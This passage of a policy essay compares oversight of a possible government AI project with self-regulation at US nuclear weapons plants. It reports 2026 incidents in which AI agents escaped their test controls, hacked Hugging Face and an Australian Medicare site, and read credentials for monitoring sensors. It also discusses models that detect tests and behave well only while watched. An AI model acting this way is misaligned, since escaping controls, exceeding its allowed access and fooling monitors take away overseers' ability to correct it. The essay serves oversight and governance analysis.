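The government can also test some models itself if the company agrees. In his June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told several agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model." Companies may ask whether a model qualifies, and may then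 give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

The order rules out using any of this as a basis for mandatory licensing. If the NSA found a model alarming, the government could warn the company and try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives it no power to block the release.

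Secrecy is reasonable for some of the tests, because a published list of the most dangerous cyberattacks would help attackers. But it means outside scientists can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA has its own interest in where the threshold is set, since a model good at breaking into computers is useful to an intelligence agency.

Another weakness is that the tests come shortly before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model could cause serious harm earlier, during training or while only the company's staff are using it, for example if someone stole it or it escaped the company's control. The order also concentrates on cyberattacks, so a model could pass while posing other dangers.

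### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

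The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to report to Trump, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. Hindustan Times lists the subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Under the charter, the force will also reportedly consider whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

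The force has already told companies that they must report such incidents at once, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Michael is designing the reporting process. The day after the force's first formal meeting, three agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes them as voluntary.

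Clayton said in October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat," according to MeriTalk (2026). At the time, the force had no law of its own to enforce. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorized its strategy. Ferguson's FTC has legal powers, but it had them before the force existed.

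The officials who chair the force and design its reporting system come from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, which would probably be among the main users of a state AI project. They therefore have more reason than an FTC chairman to want a powerful model quickly.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Its main targets are foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and it will also advise prosecutors on how to assess companies' compliance programs. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, at the start of an AI investigation and before they file charges or settle. This could make prosecutions more consistent, but it would also give Washington an early chance to intervene in a case against an AI company, as Washington did in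 the Rocky Flats case.

### Congress and California

Companies can also face checks that the White House doesn't control. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will start investigating the AI companies. Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents, as they did over Savannah River in 1988.

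California has gone further than the federal government. In November, a four-person panel chosen by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous AI system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wanted the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. These measures would directly address the soft pressure Saurous described. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week over cyberattacks by its agents.

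These recommendations would take effect only if the legislature acted on them. Even then, California probably couldn't apply them to a federally owned AI project unless Congress consented, as it did in 1992 when it let states fine DOE over its chemical waste.

| Arrangement | Who sets the safety rules | Who inspects | Who can publish findings | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | DOE, by default | DOE, by default | DOE | DOE or the President |
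| White House accord | Each company | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | The company | The company |
| Classified testing | Nobody; the NSA only decides which models are "covered" | The NSA and other agencies, if the company agrees | The government, but the process is classified | The company |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody yet; the force will advise Trump | Nobody; companies report their own incidents | The White House | Nobody on the force's authority |
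| California panel's proposals | The state | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Not settled | State officials, in an emergency |

The federal rows mostly lack an outside check, meaning someone who can inspect, publish or compel without the consent of the organization they are checking. But the companies are still exposed to lawsuits, state laws and reporters in a way that Hanford was not.

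### Safety features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes building such checks into a government project from the start. She wants its leaders to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to remain willing to give up the race if they can't win it safely, and to plan for what happens after AGI arrives. She also proposes seven safety features.

**Reporting.** Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. They would also report each time effective compute, the computing power used to train a model adjusted for improvements in method, grew by a set amount. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A project that increased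 its effective compute a hundredfold would report six times under OpenAI's threshold, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

She proposes speeding up urgent warnings with a system modeled on CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel, with someone else speaking for them to keep them anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints, not merely record them. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. This test would be easier to meet than the existing one, which requires a "substantial and specific danger."

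**Pauses.** The project would define in advance which risks require it to stop. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause, and at set checkpoints the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. The capability level that triggers a report would be well below the one that triggers a pause, to leave time to act.

Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a model wider access to other systems.

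**Audits.** Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people responsible for reducing the risk would not also measure it.

**Diplomacy and verification.** Two of the features concern other countries. One group would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of the project's weights. Another would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, possibly with controls built into the chips. This work would make it easier to stop, because a government is more likely to slow down if it can tell whether its rivals have done the same.

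**Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have in developing their successors, and people would have to supervise the work more closely as it sped up. The project would also plan how to use AI for safety research.

In this design, the project sets most of its own rules and employs its own inspectors. Reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board, selected executive branch officials, and the audit and risk teams. The public does not receive them, which is hard to avoid in a classified project, though the project could still publish summaries that reveal no technical secrets.

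The board is the most important feature because, unlike the DNFSB, it could refuse permission. But it could still lose most of its members, as the DNFSB has, so Congress would have to decide whether training could continue without the board's approval if a President left its seats vacant. If it could, an empty board would not constrain the project. Requiring approval even then would give the President a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would approve the training.

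## What the weapons record predicts for a self-regulated state AI project

If Congress created a state AI project organized like the AEC in 1947, one agency would build the models, set their safety rules, inspect the work and decide what the public could know. The record of the weapons plants supports six predictions about how that agency would behave. Each prediction depends on a condition, so it might not hold for a project designed differently.

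### Six predictions

If Congress exempts the project without setting an expiry date, the exemptions would probably outlast the emergency that justified them. Ending them would take another vote, and by then the agency would have a strong reason to lobby while few other people were paying attention. The AEC began regulating its own radioactive hazards in 1947, and DOE still does so, although the complex stopped producing warheads continuously in 1989. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when an emergency is over. The "missile gap," a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. Secret flights over the Soviet Union had produced evidence that there was no gap, but according to *Security Classification of Information*, the incumbent party's candidate could not reveal this, and he narrowly lost. Voters would find it just as hard to check a claim that China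 was about to overtake an American AI project.

Staff would know about hazards well before the project's leaders did, and the public would learn last. Warnings have to pass through managers who look worse for passing them on, and the need-to-know rule stops most people from comparing warnings from different buildings. At Savannah River, DOE's spokesmen did not know about reactor accidents that Du Pont had reported to their own agency. But this pattern requires staff who can recognize the hazard, and nobody can find out what an AI model will do as reliably as Hanford's staff could confirm that a tank was leaking.

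Secrecy would spread from facts useful to an enemy to facts that embarrass the agency. The officials who decide what to classify are often the ones who would be embarrassed, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments pointed out that the benefits of secrecy can be immediate while the harms come later. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. Some secrets also led to deception, as when people who collected the bones of stillborn infants for the government used a cover story and told themselves that a partial truth was not a lie.

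DOE later adopted a rule against this kind of secrecy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* bars officials from classifying nuclear information to conceal violations of the law, to prevent embarrassment, or to withhold facts "bearing solely" on the environment or on public or worker health. (DOE revised this part of its regulations in 2018.) The word "solely" leaves a large gap. A report that explains an iodine release by giving the fuel's cooling time is no longer solely about health. An AI project would have this problem more often, because a description of how a model broke out of its test environment may also help attackers. The prediction carries over to an AI project if its own officials decide what to classify and nobody outside can overrule them.

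The project would reward meeting deadlines more than safety, because managers find out about a missed deadline at once, while safety failures are rare and may appear years later. Rockwell earned 84 percent of its maximum award fees in the three years before the raid on Rocky Flats. The same thing could happen if the project paid contractors for meeting milestones and indemnified them against accidents, or if its leaders thought a rival was close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In it, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

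Most corrections to a self-regulated state AI project would come from outside. By the time a hazard is serious, the people inside have usually decided to accept it. Two scientists used soil samples to make the AEC admit that drums were leaking at Rocky Flats, and a judge ended DOE's exemption for chemical waste. The AEC did reduce Hanford's iodine releases on its own, but that was cheap to do. Outsiders can correct a project only if evidence exists and they have a right to look for it.

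Finally, reforms would be partial and easy to undo. A scandal briefly gives reformers an advantage, but the agency writes the detailed rules after public attention has moved on. DOE promised in 1996 to give up regulating its own nuclear safety and dropped the plan about three years later. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, found a similar opportunity after the Second World War, when governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but it had passed by 1951. The prediction applies to an AI project if a reform leaves final decisions to the project or to a President who wants it to go faster.

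| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions outlast the emergency | Congress renews them after a treaty with China or once the United States has a clear lead | Congress lets one expire on schedule |
| Staff know first | An inquiry finds written warnings that predate an accident by months and never reached the project's head | Records show that leaders received such warnings and acted on them within weeks |
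| Secrecy spreads | Released files cite publicity or lawsuits as reasons for withholding a safety report | The project regularly publishes its own embarrassing incidents without a leak or subpoena |
| Schedule outweighs safety | A contractor receives most of its bonus in a year with a serious incident | Managers who delay a major training run for safety keep their bonuses |
| Correction comes from outside | The first public account of a serious failure comes from a victim, a reporter or a court | The project discloses the failure first and fixes it |
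| Reforms are reversible | Within ten years the project refuses to show its reviewers information, or their posts stand empty | The reviewers win a dispute over access, and their powers survive a change of President |

Some of this evidence might take decades to emerge. A project with a clean public record could be safe, or it could be good at hiding its failures. Rocky Flats had a fairly clean public record in 1965. The most useful signs while the project is running are therefore those that are hard to hide, such as an expired law or an empty board seat.

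### How long the public waited

The table gives the delay between an event at a weapons site and the public's learning of it.

| Event | Date | Public learned | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of radiation weapons at Oak Ridge | 1948 | 1993 | 45 years | A senator's request to GAO |
| Tests of radiation weapons at Dugway, Utah | 1949–1952 | 1993 | 41 to 44 years | The same request |
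| Releases at Los Alamos to practice tracking radioactive clouds | 1950 | 1993 | 43 years | The same request |
| The Green Run at Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | 36 years | Requests for records by reporters and activists |
| Mercury losses at Oak Ridge | From 1950 | 1983 | 33 years | A federal employee's allegations |
| Reactor accidents at Savannah River | From 1957 | 1988 | Up to 31 years | A congressional hearing |
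| Leaking drums at Rocky Flats | 1959 | 1970 | 11 years | Two scientists' soil samples |
| Tritium in Broomfield's reservoir | April 1973 | September 1973 | 5 months | Tests by the state health department |

Six of these secrets came out between 1983 and 1993, regardless of when they began. The delays mostly reflect how long before the late Cold War each event took place, so they are a poor guide to how long a government secret usually lasts. During that decade the courts, Congress and reporters became interested in the weapons plants, and then the Soviet threat that had justified the secrecy disappeared. A state AI project that started in 2027 might face similar conditions soon or not for a very long time.

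The table also leaves out anything that is still secret. In 1993 GAO listed 13 deliberate radiation releases but warned that the government had no complete records and that there might have been others. The list later grew to several hundred. Nearly 250 of these were explosions in a canyon near Los Alamos, where researchers used radioactive lanthanum to check how evenly a bomb's explosives would crush its core, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

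The two shortest delays were both at Rocky Flats, where plutonium and tritium had left the site and someone with a laboratory measured them. Hanford's iodine had also spread beyond the site in the 1940s, but no independent scientist was testing the milk for it.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of a private company and of an Australian government service. An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or searching websites. Both cases involved private, unclassified work, so they show what can go wrong even without official secrecy.

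On July 11, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected them and stopped them two days later with the help of a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. Roughly ten days after the break-in, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried it out, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

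OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

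The Australian case took much longer to come out. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the breach on September 10, 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

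Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show that the 84-day delay had two parts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. So for up to 55 days OpenAI does not seem to have known what its agent had done, and for at least 29 days it knew but had not told Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts." OpenAI then sent its warning to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days later.

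Both cases fit the prediction that outsiders find out first or force the facts out, though OpenAI found the Australian break-in itself. They fit the prediction about staff less well. Hanford's scientists knew about the iodine as it left the stacks, but OpenAI had to search its records to learn what its agent had done eight weeks earlier. Axios reports warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but those don't show that staff knew.

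OpenAI was also slow to publish the case that affected another country's government. Its staff had already documented the Australian break-in when it released its report on Hugging Face on August 26, but Services Australia did not hear about the break-in for another two weeks. On September 16 OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior by its models, and the Australian case does not appear to have been among them. Its reporting policy puts incidents that affect other organizations on a "Slow Track." This is reasonable because publicizing a security hole before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, but it also means that incidents with outside victims can be the last to become public.

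In a classified project, officials would also have had to decide whether telling Australia would reveal a secret program, and they might have asked Australia to keep quiet. In this case, a senator asked for the correspondence, and the government released almost 100 pages of it on November 23, about five months after the break-in. Comparable documents about the Green Run were not released for 40 years.

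These incidents are also a reason not to blame governments alone. A state AI project would replace private companies that took weeks or months to tell the victims. Anyone who objects to the project because it would hide its accidents has to show that it would hide more than the companies do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Martell and Poet could detect the plutonium from Rocky Flats without the plant's help because contamination leaves evidence. The agents in the 2026 cases also left traces on other people's computers. But many of the failures that worry AI researchers would leave no evidence outside the building. A spy might copy a model's weights, or a model might have learned to deceive its operators in situations that have not yet come up. If the project never released the model, no outsider could test it. Outside correction would then be much weaker than it was for the weapons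 plants, which is a reason to expect the AI project to do worse.

Thousands of outsiders can probe an AI model once it is on sale, whereas nobody could buy a plutonium core to test. How well the weapons record predicts the outcome of a state AI project therefore depends a lot on how many of the project's models stay secret.

A sufficiently capable AI model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present, so the deception at Rocky Flats had to come from people, such as the foreman who reportedly had soft pondcrete capped to fool inspectors. A model might interfere with the monitoring instruments too. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, and Axios reports that these included credentials for sensors in its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Whatever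 the agents did with them, the waste at Hanford could not have obtained similar access to the leak detectors. An inspector of an AI project would need records of what models did in ordinary use, kept where the models could not alter them.

AI failures can also happen faster. The leaks at Hanford developed over years, while the main events before and during the attack on Hugging Face took a week. An advisory board that waits months for an answer to its recommendations can improve next year's rules, but it cannot interrupt events that move this quickly. For this reason, some of the scholars Hatz reviews doubt that any institution modeled on nuclear oversight could keep up with AI. However, fast failures are harder to ignore. Hanford's managers could put off dealing with leaking tanks, but nobody could have done that with an agent running code on another company's servers.

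The project would also start with many more outside experts than the AEC did. In 1947 most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. Today researchers in universities, companies and nonprofits study advanced AI. Hugging Face stopped the attack with a model made in another country, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later wrote a 91-page analysis of it. These outside experts are the best reason to think that a state AI project would not repeat the AEC's record. But the government could hire many of them, and their security clearances would then limit what they could tell the public. It could also reserve most of the computing power that outside researchers need.

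The law has also changed since the AEC carried out the Green Run, when no formal body of law limited what the government could release into the air. Congress has since given the public a right to request agency records, put inspectors general in the major departments and protected federal employees who report wrongdoing. But agencies can withhold properly classified records, and the law generally protects employees who reveal secrets only if they tell someone authorized to hear them, such as an inspector general. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments asked whether something like the Green Run could happen again and gave "a qualified yes." Environmental rules apply to secret programs, it explained, but the government lacked some of the procedures needed to make sure the programs followed them. Hardly any federal rules would restrict a secret program's experiments with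 AI models.

One legal difference favors the AI project. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically (Federal Register, 2018). Secrets about AI would mostly fall under the ordinary classification system, in which documents are generally declassified after 25 years unless an agency claims an exception. Congress could remove this advantage by creating an AI version of Restricted Data.

### The debate over nuclear analogies

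Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They mostly concern the invention of the bomb, the arms race, international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the regulation of civilian nuclear power. They rarely cover how the American weapons plants regulated themselves, although that may be closer to a state AI project than any of these topics.

Many writers doubt that nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for AI. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that the bomb was dangerous, but there is no such agreement about AI.

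Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even if they are not similar. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, shows that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously, and contains mistakes to avoid. Hatz also thinks the differences can be instructive, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

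This is right about vocabulary, but it holds warnings to too low a standard. A past mistake is a warning only if its cause is present again. Rockwell's bonuses, for example, are relevant mainly to an AI project that pays its contractors in a similar way. Each of the six predictions therefore needs its own condition.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes a more modest position in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He recommends reading the history "not as a map" but as another traveler's account of a journey in a nearby land. He points out that the world is not now on the brink of total war, as it was in the early 1940s, and that companies rather than governments may develop AI. Both differences seem less reassuring if a government starts an AI project to beat China. Ord also warns against relying on secrecy to gain time. Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos,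 and according to Hatz, Ord expects that rivals of a secret AI project would likewise stay close behind. If so, secrecy could leave hazards unreported without preserving the project's lead for long.

The best argument against using the weapons plants as a precedent is that they neglected a different kind of hazard. The leaks at Hanford and Rocky Flats were by-products that did not stop production, so managers could ignore them and still do their jobs. In an AI project, the dangerous thing would be the product itself. A model that disobeys its operators is of little use to them, and the project's leaders would be among the first to suffer if they lost control of it. They would have good reasons to be careful, much as Rickover did with submarine reactors. On this view, the record predicts that a state AI project would neglect harm to its neighbors, but it predicts nothing about the catastrophes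 people fear most.

This objection is strong, but it has two weaknesses. First, the AEC and its successors did not take good care of everything their mission required. The tritium reactors at Savannah River, for example, had serious accidents. Second, a dangerous model may not be useless. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was highly capable, and some of what made it dangerous also made it valuable. Developers will notice and fix a model that fails at its ordinary work. But if a model does that work very well and misbehaves rarely or out of sight, the problem may go unfixed, like leaking tanks at a separation plant that meets its targets.

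Another objection is that this is a single case, a limitation Zaidi and Dafoe also note in their own study of early nuclear diplomacy. The weapons plants are also well documented partly because they went so badly wrong, so they are not a fair sample of agencies that regulate themselves. Taken alone, they show that the six problems can occur together and persist for decades, but not how often this happens.

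### Designs for cleared outside review

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recommended that the government develop a substitute for public scrutiny when it has to keep documents secret. The obvious substitute is a group of people who hold security clearances but do not answer to the project. Several bodies have played a similar role, with very different powers.

| Design | What reviewers can see | What they can publish | What they can compel | Nuclear precedent |
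|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by invitation | What the project chooses to show | Usually a report, if the project agrees | Nothing | The National Research Council's 1987 study of DOE's reactors |
| Cleared auditors who work for Congress | Most records, if Congress asks | An unclassified version | Nothing directly | GAO's 1993 study of the Green Run |
| Standing advisory board | Everything it needs, in law | Recommendations and the agency's answers | A reply | DNFSB |
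| Board that orders the release of records | Records on its subject | The records themselves, even if the agency objects | Publication | None with this power; DOE's Openness Advisory Panel could only advise |
| Licensing regulator | Everything relevant to the license | Its decisions, with secrets removed | A halt to the work | None at American weapons plants; Britain's since 1997 |

Review by invitation is the easiest kind to arrange and to limit. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included many of the most important events, but it excluded the warning signs OpenAI had seen weeks before. It also excluded July 19, when, Axios reports, the agents found a weakness in a machine underlying their test environment. A company can set such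 limits for innocent reasons, such as getting a report out quickly, but OpenAI still chose which days the reviewers would examine. DOE's contractors had a similar advantage when they drafted the reports on their own performance.

Auditors with security clearances have a better record. On June 30, 1993, GAO gave the Senate a classified report on the Green Run and other releases, and an unclassified report followed that November. GAO's staff could read the passages that the Air Force was still withholding, so they could check the rumors about the test's purpose, which an uncleared scientist could not have done. But GAO examined the test 44 years after it took place, because a senator had asked. An AI project would need auditors who already worked inside it and had the right to choose what to investigate.

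A standing board such as the DNFSB can do that, though DOE has recently refused some of its requests, and an agency can reject its advice. A state AI project could easily have the same problems. It would help if the law let the board take a refusal to a judge with the necessary clearance, rather than leaving it to complain to Congress.

The power to publish against an agency's wishes has hardly any nuclear precedent. DOE's Openness Advisory Panel, which began work in 1996, could only advise the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board on what the department should declassify. A better model is the Assassination Records Review Board (ARRB), which handled the records of President Kennedy's assassination. In the 1990s Congress gave its members, five private citizens, what the board itself called "unprecedented powers" to make agencies release long-secret records. The ARRB dealt with one event, three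 decades old. A similar board for AI could review the report on each serious incident after a fixed time, perhaps a year, and decide how much of it to release. It might start from the advice in the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) to keep the classified areas as small as possible. This would address the spread of secrecy directly, because officials who wanted to hide an embarrassing report would know that someone else would read it.

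Only a licensing regulator could stop the work. One of the proposals that Hatz describes would require developers to show that certain risks were below a set level before they went ahead, as owners of civilian reactors must. Inspectors would not have to prove that a model was dangerous, and the project would have to wait if nobody could tell either way. That is a great advantage when tests are unreliable, but a government in a race would resist the requirement for the same reason. The regulator would also need staff who understood the models as well as the project's own engineers did, and such people are expensive and scarce. Other proposals in Hatz's review would divide the job between private auditors, who would check management and security under public supervision, and a government body, which would test the models' most dangerous abilities itself.

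All these designs depend on who grants the clearances. If the project granted them, it could keep out critics by rejecting their applications or taking a year to process them. Another agency could decide on the applications instead, by a set deadline.

A project's leaders would probably object that every additional person with access is another possible spy. The added risk is real but fairly small. If a project had 3,000 cleared employees, 30 cleared reviewers would increase the number of people who could betray it by 1 percent, and the reviewers would not all need copies of the weights. The project could also let them work only on its own computers. The greater danger may be to the reviewers' independence. People who spend years inside a secret program, and cannot discuss it with anyone outside, may come to see its hazards as its managers do. Fixed terms would help, and so would recruiting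 some reviewers from universities they could return to.
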